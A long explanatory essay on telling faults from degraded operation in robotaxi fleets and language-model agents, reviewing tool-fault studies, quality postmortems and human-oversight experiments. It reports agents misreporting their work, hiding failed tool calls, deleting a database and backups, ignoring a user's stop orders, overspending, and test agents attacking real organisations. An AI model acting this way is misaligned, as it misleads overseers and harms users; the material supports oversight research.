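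The hundred cars may not have broken down themselves. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days later, says that the cars lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered their designed response to danger, stopping where they were. It gives no source, and Baidu had offered no explanation in the weeks after the event. If the commentary is right, the platform or its link malfunctioned, and the cars went into their fallback mode. Stopping in a middle lane of a ring road was then a design insufficiency, much like waiting at a dark junction. Both fleets depended on remote help and had no good plan for operating without it.

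In the first hour, both events required nearly the same actions from responders, who had to get the passengers out and clear the road. The events differed in when service could reasonably resume. Waymo could resume the next day because the power was back and the condition that caused the overload had gone. In Wuhan, restarting without a repair would have risked the same stop on any evening.

Apollo Go stayed off the city's streets for about four months. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported on 3 August that passengers could call its cars again in three districts. Meanwhile, China stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that China was granting them again by late July.

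### Rules on remote assistance

Regulators have so far addressed remote assistance mostly piecemeal. After the blackout, California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers are safe, accountable and responsive. A state law, AB 1777, governs how driverless cars and first responders interact at emergency sites, including orders that keep the cars out of an area. The supervisor who called the San Francisco hearing contrasted the law's 30-second limit with the wait of about 50 minutes that dispatchers had described.

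Requiring a fast answer to fire crews is sensible, but it doesn't limit how many cars may be waiting for the same assistants. San Francisco came closer to such a limit when it asked the Public Utilities Commission for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet and are tested in exercises with the city, along with data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo told the commission that the blackout had raised no safety or reliability issues that needed to be addressed in that proceeding. That is hard to reconcile with the 40-minute ambulance delay, even if the company has since fixed the immediate cause.

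China's written rules go further. Its first mandatory safety standard for automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027 and sets requirements for when and how a car must carry out a minimum-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. According to the commentary on Wuhan, the June draft required a car to handle the situation with its own systems when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. That would address both the lost link in Wuhan and the unanswered requests in San Francisco, as long as handling the situation means more than stopping in the lane.

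## Faults and fallbacks in language-model agents

A software agent that loses its search tool can still produce a fluent, complete-looking report, so its supervisor may not notice that anything went wrong. By contrast, a robotaxi visibly stops in the road when it loses its remote help.

### The parts of an agent

An agent built on a language model has five main parts:

- the model, which writes text and chooses the next step;
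- the instructions, which include the user's request and the system prompt, a standing text that the operator supplies with every request;
- the memory, meaning the conversation so far and any saved notes;
- the tools, which are programs the agent can call, such as a web search;
- the serving infrastructure, the computers and software that run the model and carry requests to it.

Each part can meet bad conditions or develop a fault, as in these examples.

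| Part | Bad conditions, handled as designed | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The main model is unavailable, so a smaller one takes over and the screen shows this | An update installs the wrong model under the old name |
| Instructions | The user doesn't answer a question, so the agent does only the part that is clear | An editing slip deletes a rule from the system prompt |
| Memory | The conversation grows too long, so a summary replaces it | A bug erases the agent's earlier reasoning at every turn |
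| Tools | The search service is busy, so the agent waits and tries again | The search tool returns results for a different query |
| Serving infrastructure | Heavy traffic makes answers slower | Requests go to servers configured for another purpose |

Most of these faults and fallbacks look the same to a supervisor, who sees an agent that has become slower or worse. For example, a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so a long session eventually runs out of room. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then has the model summarise the conversation and starts afresh from the summary. The Codex team's tests confirmed that performance falls as summaries accumulate in a session. A programmer who finds the agent forgetful after the third summary is therefore seeing degraded operation, and a new conversation should help. If the agent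 forgets things five minutes into a session, a bug is more likely.

### A research agent without its search tool

Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on this year's changes to flood insurance in three countries. The agent calls its search tool and gets the reply "access denied" because the operator's subscription has lapsed. The search service has failed, which leaves the agent in a degraded condition. The agent can respond in at least three ways.

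| Response | What the user receives | What the log shows | Which case it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the loss | A partial report from the user's own files, with a note that search was unavailable | Denied calls, then an answer that mentions them | Degraded operation, if the design provides for it |
| Answer from memory without saying so | A full report, possibly with last year's rules | Denied calls, then an answer that doesn't mention them | Malfunction if the instructions require sources; otherwise design insufficiency |
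| Retry until time runs out | Nothing, or a timeout message | Dozens of nearly identical denied calls | Design insufficiency if nobody set a retry limit; malfunction if a limit exists and didn't work |

A user who sees only the output would probably like the second response best, although it is a silent failure. In the log, the first two responses look the same until the last step, so the supervisor has to check whether each claim about this year came from a successful search.

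Answering from memory is fine if the agent labels the answer as coming from memory. A few retries are also sensible, since a busy search service may recover within a minute, but they won't fix a lapsed subscription until someone pays.

### Injecting faults into tools

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle this kind of loss. The agents reached their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A program the researchers placed on that connection could return an error, corrupt or delay a result, or never reply.

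To choose a realistic mix of faults, the researchers had a language model classify 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP projects. In the resulting mix, 71% of the faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. About 91% were permanent, meaning that once they started, they affected every later call in the run. People rarely report problems that go away on their own, so the mix probably overstates the share of permanent faults, and the researchers treat it as a stress test.

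The experiment used two openly available models from the gpt-oss family, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model ran in three agent frameworks, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. In each framework, each model attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: no added program, the program without faults, and the program with faults. This gave 1,350 runs in total. Another language model scored the answers.

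Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 420 of the 450 runs with faults finished, so a supervisor watching only for timeouts and crashes would have caught 30. The most common outcome, in 56% of runs, was a finished answer of substantially lower quality.

The researchers also recorded what the agent did immediately after each of 1,302 faulty calls:

| Framework | Called another tool | Called the same tool again | Stopped using tools and answered |
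|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Bench | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| LangChain | 33% | 24% | 44% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 33% | 18% | 49% |
| All three | 57% | 21% | 22% |

The bottom row mostly reflects MCP-Bench, which had far more calls than the other two. The frameworks ran the same models, so a supervisor can't predict from the model's name alone how an agent will react to a lost tool. The last column also combines agents that admitted the loss with agents that filled the gap from memory, and that difference matters most to a supervisor.

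The researchers also counted runs in which the agent gave a plausible answer with little or no evidence from tools. They found 27 among the 450 runs with faults, and 21 and 16 in the two conditions without faults. In 17 of the 27, the agent never called a tool, so no fault could have affected it. These agents seem to answer from memory out of habit more than in reaction to broken tools.

The scoring rewarded this habit. One agent converted units without a tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but only 1.2 for tool use. Another said it couldn't query its map search and offered to try a different approach. That is roughly what a supervisor would want, but the agent scored zero on everything. A developer who tuned an agent to raise such scores could train it to hide such failures.

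In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, no agent worked out whether an error was permanent or temporary. Agents typically guessed that they had formatted the request wrongly and tried again with a small change, in one run 12 times in a row. They made more faulty calls when results were permanently garbled (an average of 7.5 per run) than when they received permanent error messages (4.2), presumably because a garbled result is marked as a success.

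The title of the paper continues "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", and the larger model did keep no bigger a share of its normal score with faults than the smaller one. It also finished fewer of its runs with faults, 91.1% against 95.6%, though about half of that gap existed without faults. But the statistical uncertainty is large enough that either model could have a modest advantage, and two models from one family can't show what a much more capable one would do. It is safer not to assume that a bigger model copes better until someone has tested it.

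The study provides little evidence about brief failures, where retrying would help, because only nine of the 1,905 faults that actually occurred were transient or intermittent.

### When a weaker model takes over

An agent can also get worse while all its tools work. Chen and colleagues created this situation to test MeshHeal, the system in which agents score one another's work. Six agents did 504 tasks, and after the first 252, the researchers switched two of them from a model with 120 billion parameters to one with 1 billion. The agents' names, connections and declared abilities stayed the same, so any check on whether they were running would have missed the switch.

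MeshHeal looks for the change in the scores. A neighbour with the right ability rates each piece of work from 0 to 1, and a pair of reviewers takes over if the rating is low or inconsistent. The software then calculates how far the agent fell short of its neighbours' recent average on the same kind of task. It averages the last eight shortfalls and compares them with those of healthy neighbours:

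z = (agent's mean shortfall − neighbours' median shortfall) ÷ neighbours' spread

The spread measures how much the neighbours' shortfalls vary, and the software keeps it at 0.10 or higher. When *z* reaches 1.2, every piece of the agent's work gets a stricter review. If *z* is 2 or more on two updates in a row, the agent gets no more ordinary work.

In one check, healthy agents averaged a rating of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. If the neighbours' median shortfall is zero and their spread is at its minimum of 0.10, an agent that keeps scoring 0.08 has a mean shortfall of 0.81 and a *z* of about 8. One such score among seven normal ones gives a mean shortfall of only 0.10 and a *z* of about 1, so a single bad answer doesn't count as a fault.

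In a longer test of 630 tasks, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one degraded agent and 12 to exclude the other, and never more than 22. After the researchers restored the good model, the agents needed about 45 tasks to return to normal work. Comparing agents with their neighbours also worked better than simpler rules. A fixed pass mark wrongly excluded all four healthy agents with one of the two pairs of models tested, while MeshHeal excluded only the two degraded agents with either pair.

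The group's accuracy was 83.1% before the switch and hardly changed after it. That is good for the users, but a supervisor who watched only the final answers would not have learned that a third of the agents were impaired. The fault appears only in the log of excluded agents.

Replacing a 120-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter model is a drastic fault. But if an agent's ratings fell by only 0.03, its *z* would rise by at most 0.3, and MeshHeal would do nothing.

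### A telescope with four levels of fallback

Some designs make the loss of a model visible by giving each stage of degradation a name and logging every change. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe one for a solar telescope at Ganyu in China, where they began installing it in April 2026. Three agents watch the quality of the data, the clouds and the Sun's active regions, and a language model combines their reports and decides what to observe. The system has four levels:

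- Level 0: a remote language model makes the decisions.
- Level 1: the network is down, so the three agents send plain summaries of their data, and a model on a local computer is meant to take over the decisions.
- Level 2: the local model has failed too, and the telescope's older scheduler takes over, using fixed rules.
- Level 3: people run the telescope by hand.

A health check contacts the remote model at regular intervals. If three attempts in a row fail, each with a five-second limit, the system drops to level 1 in under a minute. One successful attempt brings it back to level 0. The software records the time of every switch, so an astronomer who finds a poor set of images can look up which level was running at the time.

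The check tests only whether the remote model responds, so it would miss a model that replies promptly but badly, as the heartbeats did in Azure's gray failures. The return to level 0 also seems too quick. On an unreliable link, a single reply restores the remote model, and three more attempts must fail before the system stops using it again.

Tong and colleagues say the system can never become less capable than the old scheduler, because separate layers check each command before it reaches the telescope. But those layers check commands against the limits of the equipment, so a command can be safe for the telescope and still waste an hour of clear sky that the old scheduler would have used.

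They acknowledge that they have used the system at only one site and never in heavy snow or a dust storm, and that most of the validation replayed archived observations. They also haven't compared the local model with the remote one, because the station lacks the hardware. This last gap is serious because the final system will run on an isolated network with only the local model, so the untested fallback will become the normal mode.

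### When users and internal tests disagree

A model that responds promptly with worse answers is a real problem. In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company behind the Claude models explained why some of its users had been getting poor answers. Three bugs in the serving infrastructure overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to one model, Sonnet 4, went to servers configured for a coming version with a much larger memory. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first.
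- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made a model choose very unlikely words, such as Thai ones in the middle of an English answer.
- A change to the code that selects each next word, deployed at about the same time, set off a hidden bug in a compiler (a program that translates code for the hardware). Sometimes the most likely word disappeared from consideration.

In early August, some users began to complain that the model had got worse. Anthropic's tests looked normal for about three weeks, and the company opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. The first fixes came on 2 and 4 September. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic considered the matter resolved on 17 September.

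Part of the delay arose because the bug initially had little effect on test scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally gets 80% right, and a misdirected question is 20 percentage points less likely to get a right answer. With 0.8% of questions misdirected, the score falls by 0.16 points. Nobody would notice, because chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one set of questions to the next. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the routing bug much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The same test score would then fall by 3.2 points, which might be just enough to notice.

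Individual users had a clearer view, because the routing tended to send all of a person's follow-up requests to the same server. Some people got only misdirected answers for a whole session, while others noticed no change, so the two groups' reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic gives further reasons why the faults were hard to find. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so Anthropic's tests missed the damage. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The compiler bug came and went depending on unrelated details, including whether debugging tools were on. An earlier workaround had also hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause.

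The early complaints were hard to use because people complain about every model, so some of them may have had nothing to do with the bugs. A company that investigated every rise in complaints would waste a lot of time, but this one waited too long to investigate.

### The same problem again

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another run of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The model had not changed for developers who used it directly, so the problem had to be in the software around it. The last column applies the definitions in this reference.

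| Date in 2026 | Change | Outcome | Which case it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | The agent reasons less by default, to save time | Anthropic reversed it on 7 April | Design insufficiency: the agent did what its designers chose |
| 26 March | After an idle hour, the software should clear old reasoning once, but clears it at every turn | Anthropic fixed it on 10 April | Malfunction |
| 16 April | A new instruction limits the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | Anthropic removed it on 20 April | Design insufficiency |

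All three problems made the agent seem less intelligent to users. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce the problems in tests or through its staff's own use. The tests it ran before adding the length limits had shown no decline, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's staff were using different versions of the software from the public. It also reports an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her findings, but the symptoms largely match. An outsider with enough logs could therefore detect a decline that the company's own tests had missed.

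In October 2025, after weeks of public complaints that OpenAI's Codex agent had got worse, Tibo of the Codex team reported that they had found no single large cause. The team found slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the agent switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. People were also using the agent differently, with more tools attached and more sessions long enough to need summaries, so part of the apparent decline probably came from harder work.

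These companies are reporting on their own products, and outsiders can't check most of the details, such as Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

### Telling a changed model from harder work

A known-answer test is a task whose correct result the supervisor already knows. An operator can run a fixed set of these tests every day, on the same software and servers that users rely on, and keep a version record of every part of the agent: the model, the system prompt, the tools, the framework and the hardware. If the test score holds steady while users' results get worse, the users' tasks have probably become harder. If the score falls too, something in the agent has changed, and the version record can help locate the change.

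| Score on fixed tasks | Version record | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | One part has just changed | That part: restore the old version and run the tasks again |
| Falls | No change | The servers, an outside service, or a change nobody recorded |
| Steady | No change | The users' tasks |
| Steady | One part has just changed | Whether the fixed tasks exercise that part at all |

The Codex team did much of this after the fact. It reran the same tests on every version since 0.40, on different hardware, and with and without web search. It also compared the exact text that reached the model over several months and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

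Detecting a small decline takes many tests. If an agent normally gets 80% of answers right, you need about 1,400 answers from before a change and 1,400 from after it for a drop of 3 percentage points to equal twice the standard error (the usual measure of how far chance moves a result). Using the same tasks both times reduces that number, because differences in difficulty cancel out.

The tasks also have to resemble real use. A test that starts a fresh session each time would have missed Anthropic's bug of 26 March, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. A task meant to check the search tool shouldn't have an answer the model can give without searching, or the agent may pass with the tool broken, like the agent that converted units without using a tool. The operator could instead invent a fact, put it in a document that the agent can find only with the search tool, and ask the agent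 for it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, agents acted on real organisations during tests in environments that people had set up wrongly. In a simplified version, the organisers intend to give the agent a sealed copy of a network but leave a connection to the outside open by mistake. They tell the agent that everything it can reach belongs to the test, so when it finds a real company's system, it treats that system as part of the exercise.

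One answer is that the environment malfunctioned, because it was supposed to be sealed and wasn't. The agent acted on false information, much as the autothrottle on flight 1951 did, and the same actions would have counted as success in a sealed copy of the environment.

Others blame the agent, arguing that a careful human tester who came across what looked like a real company would stop and ask. Even weak evidence can justify a pause, so this argument can hold even if, as the agent's defenders say, good tests look realistic and a convincing company name proves little. Suppose one test environment in 1,000 has a leak, and the agent sees something 20 times as likely on a real system as on an imitation. The chance that the system is real is then about 2%. If attacking a real company is 99 times as bad as pausing needlessly, the agent should pause whenever that chance is above 1%.

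A third answer is that the instructions were inadequate because they didn't list the systems the agent could touch or tell it what to do if a system seemed real. Without such a rule, it is hard to say what the agent departed from. But a rule to stop at anything realistic could also make the agent stop in every good test, because good tests are realistic.

All three can be true at once. To see how much each contributed, the organisers could repeat the test in a properly sealed environment, with strong signs that one system is real, and vary the instructions. If the agent stops without a special rule, the open connection was the main problem. If it stops only with such a rule, the instructions were also inadequate. If it carries on despite the rule, the agent looks at fault, although it may have worked out, correctly this time, that the system was an imitation.

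Closing the connection doesn't have to wait for an agreed answer. Before each run, the organisers can do a known-answer test of the environment by trying to reach an outside address from inside it. The attempt should fail.

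## How well people notice that a language-model agent has gone wrong

People usually give an agent a task because they don't have the answer, so they can't run a known-answer test and must judge the result by how it looks and by the agent's account of its work. In two recent experiments, people missed 46% and 61% of the errors researchers showed them, often while feeling fairly sure of their judgement.

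### Small errors in long records

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft interface for an agent that uses a web browser. The interface shows a trace, a log written for users that contains the agent's plan, each action with a reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company had the agent do three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetizer recipes, and work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Although the participants could step in at any time, 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong.

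In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

Nine of the 12 participants found the traces too long or repetitive. A line that reveals an error, such as one about an estimated price, is easy to miss among dozens of ordinary lines, and a summary may leave it out. Some people also noticed a warning sign but ignored it. One saw that the agent wasn't using an aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

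### A reasonable process taken as proof

The second study tested three shorter ways to present a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used each design to judge three answers, two of which were wrong. They could also reply that they didn't have enough information, which the researchers accepted as correct for some tasks.

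| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each design had its own tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain these results. The reasons people gave for their mistakes may be more informative. Six of the 12 defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable.

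A sensible plan is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because wrong answers usually follow from one too. In the aquarium task, the right plan is to look up the prices, multiply the daily prices by four for the four visits, and compare the totals. The plan is the same whether the agent found the youth price or made it up. Suppose 95% of correct runs and 90% of incorrect runs follow a sensible plan, and half of all answers are wrong. Seeing a sensible plan then lowers the chance of an error only from 50% to 49%.

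People still needed to know something about the process. Some found the specification confusing because it wasn't tied to the order of events, and they returned to the full trace more often with it than with the other designs.

### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had found something that contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot.

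Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the web freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| Answer and judgement | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
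| Wrong, and the person noticed | 13 answers, confidence 3.5, 271 seconds | 13 answers, confidence 4.2, 230 seconds |
| Wrong, but the person accepted it | 11 answers, confidence 3.6, 252 seconds | 11 answers, confidence 4.8, 234 seconds |
| Right, and the person accepted it | 22 answers, confidence 5.0, 208 seconds | 24 answers, confidence 4.7, 211 seconds |
| Right, but the person rejected it | 2 answers, confidence 1.5, 151 seconds | None |

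People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they rejected two fewer right answers. For a supervisor who mainly worries about missed errors, the only benefit would have been about 40 seconds saved on each error caught.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard interface, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases.

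The study was small, and most of its effects could be due to chance. Only the rise in participants' confidence when they missed an error has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

The green ticks may explain some of the misplaced confidence. They looked like separate checks, but the researchers had written the annotations by hand to match the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

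### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined more closely where checking fails. They asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect, which the automatic tests didn't catch. In the other two, the tests failed and a comment explained the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

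Participants readily dealt with the visible failures, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. The researchers judged how far people got in each task from their messages, test runs and other actions.

| How far the person got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
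| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Ran a test that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most people who missed a defect had done some checking, but they hadn't run a test that would give a different result if the code was wrong. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the total should be zero and the code would return the full charge.

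Some participants asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. That can help, but an agent that has misread a requirement may repeat the mistake in its tests. The person then sees that the tests passed and may not know what they leave out.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people who often delegate to agents are not necessarily better at checking them.

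### Lapses that people do not notice

Before the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some said they deliberately checked less when a task didn't matter much. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

In the experiment too, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their code was correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed.

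People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 3.5 when they didn't. But a rating was useful only when compared with that person's usual ratings, because some people always rate themselves highly.

The researchers also looked for outward signs of good checking. People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so counting keystrokes would probably underrate their attention. Eye movements, heart measurements and breathing did not reliably indicate good checking.

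A visible failure may make people more careful, but a single correct result may be enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct result came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and some tasks were much harder than others, so this is weak evidence.

### Agents on manipulative web pages

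An agent can also produce a bad result because someone designed a web page to mislead visitors. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites, each with one manipulative feature, such as a box ticked in advance. In one test, an agent had to subscribe to a video creator, and a confusingly worded question led it to agree to personalised advertising as well.

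The agent pursued its goal and worked as built, but its design didn't handle the hostile environment well, so this was a design insufficiency. Two other agents mentioned a ticked data-sharing box in their reasoning but left it ticked because changing it wasn't part of the task.

Tang and colleagues then had 22 people do eight tasks alone and watch recordings of OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, doing another eight. Viewers could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it. Viewers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. The paper reports an improvement in 14 tasks because it includes the four ties.

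Operator was probably responsible for some of this success. In earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. In those 11 tasks, people watching it avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. In the five where Operator had stopped to ask, and people's judgement mattered most, they avoided it 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone.

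Although the viewers avoided more manipulations, they noticed fewer. They reported noticing none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Many looked only at the item or browser tab the agent had chosen. Viewers often stopped the agent because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this protected them from manipulations they hadn't seen.

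The person's reason for stopping the agent doesn't matter for that task, but it matters afterwards, because someone who blames the agent's carelessness may return to the same page and do the task by hand. In most of the tests where the two differed, working by hand was less safe than using the agent.

### Failures that users expect to miss

Laboratory tests cover only the errors that researchers choose. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected reports of failures in everyday use by searching 163,487 Reddit posts with the help of a language model. They found 4,367 posts about agents that had handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and sorted the failures into 23 categories. The most common, at 15% of reported failures, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In 10% of reported failures, the agent claimed to have done work that it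 hadn't.

Next, 73 experienced users each read descriptions of five categories of failure and rated how serious and how noticeable each would be. The categories they considered more serious, such as getting round a security control, also tended to be the ones they considered harder to notice. Excessive flattery, by contrast, is visible in the agent's replies.

These ratings are opinions about how easy failures are to notice, since nobody in the study had to find one. People who missed a failure will also not report having experienced it, so failures that are hard to notice will seem rare. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that people who reported experiencing a failure rated it as easier to notice than did people who only considered it plausible.

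People also struggle to recall failures without a prompt. Only 36 of the 73 people could describe a specific failure before reading the descriptions. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, yet 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. An organisation that asks its staff to report "any problems" with an agent may therefore hear about only a few kinds. Giving staff a list of examples would probably produce better reports.

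Mittal and colleagues left out posts about outages, slow servers and tasks that were too hard for the agent. That makes sense for a study of how agents carry out delegated work, but it removes the cases where a supervisor has to tell a faulty agent from bad conditions. An agent that runs for an hour without progress may be stuck in a loop or waiting for a server. The posts in the sample mostly reflect the user's view of the cause.

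### What the deployment lets a supervisor do

Noticing a failure helps only if the supervisor can still do something about it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, argue that this depends on how people deploy an agent as well as on the model. They studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 12 failure modes in three stages:

- during the task: an unclear role for the agent, information of unclear origin, limited visibility, insufficient control, and actions beyond what the user requested;
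- once something has gone wrong: an undetected failure, no time to intervene, an unsuccessful intervention or handover, and no effective repair;
- over long use: drifting behaviour, permissions that extend beyond their original purpose, and unhealthy dependence on the agent.

In 453 of the incidents, a person was involved in each step. In the other 242, the agent did more by itself between points of human involvement. All 12 modes occurred in both groups, but in different proportions. Lack of time to intervene was a problem in 22% of the more autonomous cases and 1% of the others. Undetected failures were less common in the more autonomous cases, at 16% compared with 25%.

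A coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another case, a user noticed in good time that an agent was deleting her emails, but it kept going even though she repeatedly told it to stop from her phone. She lost more than 200 messages before she reached her computer and ended the program.

The incident counts don't measure how common each failure is, because the databases contain only failures that someone noticed and made public. Most of the highly autonomous agents are recent, so differences between the two groups may partly reflect newer technology. Each incident also happened under one set of permissions and controls, so nobody observed the same model doing the same task under a different set.

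Still, in some cases the argument needs little statistical support. A journalist asked Operator to find cheap eggs, but it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent with permission to search but not to pay couldn't have spent his money, even if it had returned a poor list of eggs. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the argument properly by keeping the model and task the same while varying what the user can see, stop and undo.

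### Comparing the interface remedies

Summaries that expand to show individual steps reduce how much of an agent's trace people have to read. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted this kind of summary, and the new interface gave them one. It may have saved time, but it didn't help them catch more errors. People still have to know which steps to expand, and they have little reason to expand any when the summary looks complete.

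Listing assumptions explicitly is more promising because it shows choices that a summary tends to hide. For example, listing "The youth price is an estimate" would have drawn attention to the most common error in the aquarium task. Participants praised the lists, and some used them to find mistakes, but the researchers had written the lists by hand. An automatically generated list might omit the most important assumptions, since a program that has misunderstood a task may fail to detect that it made any.

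Interfaces can also compare the agent's work with what the user asked for. Mittal and colleagues recommend organising the record around the user's goals instead of listing actions in order, and previewing the whole task before the agent starts, but they haven't tested such an interface. The nearest tested version is the requirements in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, but the ticks on those requirements depended on the agent's own account of its work.

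Each tick would be better based on evidence from outside the agent. For the pizza order, the interface could count the items in the basket instead of repeating the number in the log. Counting items is easy, but a question such as whether the agent consulted enough sources is hard to check this way. Users also change what they want during a task, so the requirements would need updating.

For code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest telling users what the passed tests do not cover. A message such as "No test includes a refund" would have pointed people directly to the billing defect. They haven't tried this either. It seems to me the easiest of these ideas to try, because a program can compare a list of requirements with a list of tests without judging whether the code is right.

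Participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always looked at what the agent was doing when it asked them to confirm, but they still often approved a manipulative page. A confirmation request should therefore state what the person would be agreeing to.

### Detecting an error and naming its cause

None of the five studies tests whether people can tell a faulty agent from bad conditions or an inadequate design.

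| Study | What people had to do | Did they have to detect an error? | Did the study score them on naming its cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge whether an answer was right and explain why | Yes | No |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Submit working code | Yes, and repair it | Only in part: they had to find the defect in the code, but not why the agent made it |
| Tang and colleagues | Let an agent continue or stop it | Yes, in effect | No, though they reported whether they had noticed a manipulation |
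| Mittal and colleagues | Rate descriptions of failures | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing; the study analysed incident reports | No | No |

A user who notices that the agent estimated the aquarium price has detected a problem but may not know its cause. The website may not list the price, the page may have failed to load, or the agent may not have scrolled far enough. The instructions may also have allowed estimates. Depending on the cause, the user should phone the aquarium, try again later, report a fault or change the instructions. The yellow question mark in the new interface would show only that the agent hadn't found the price.

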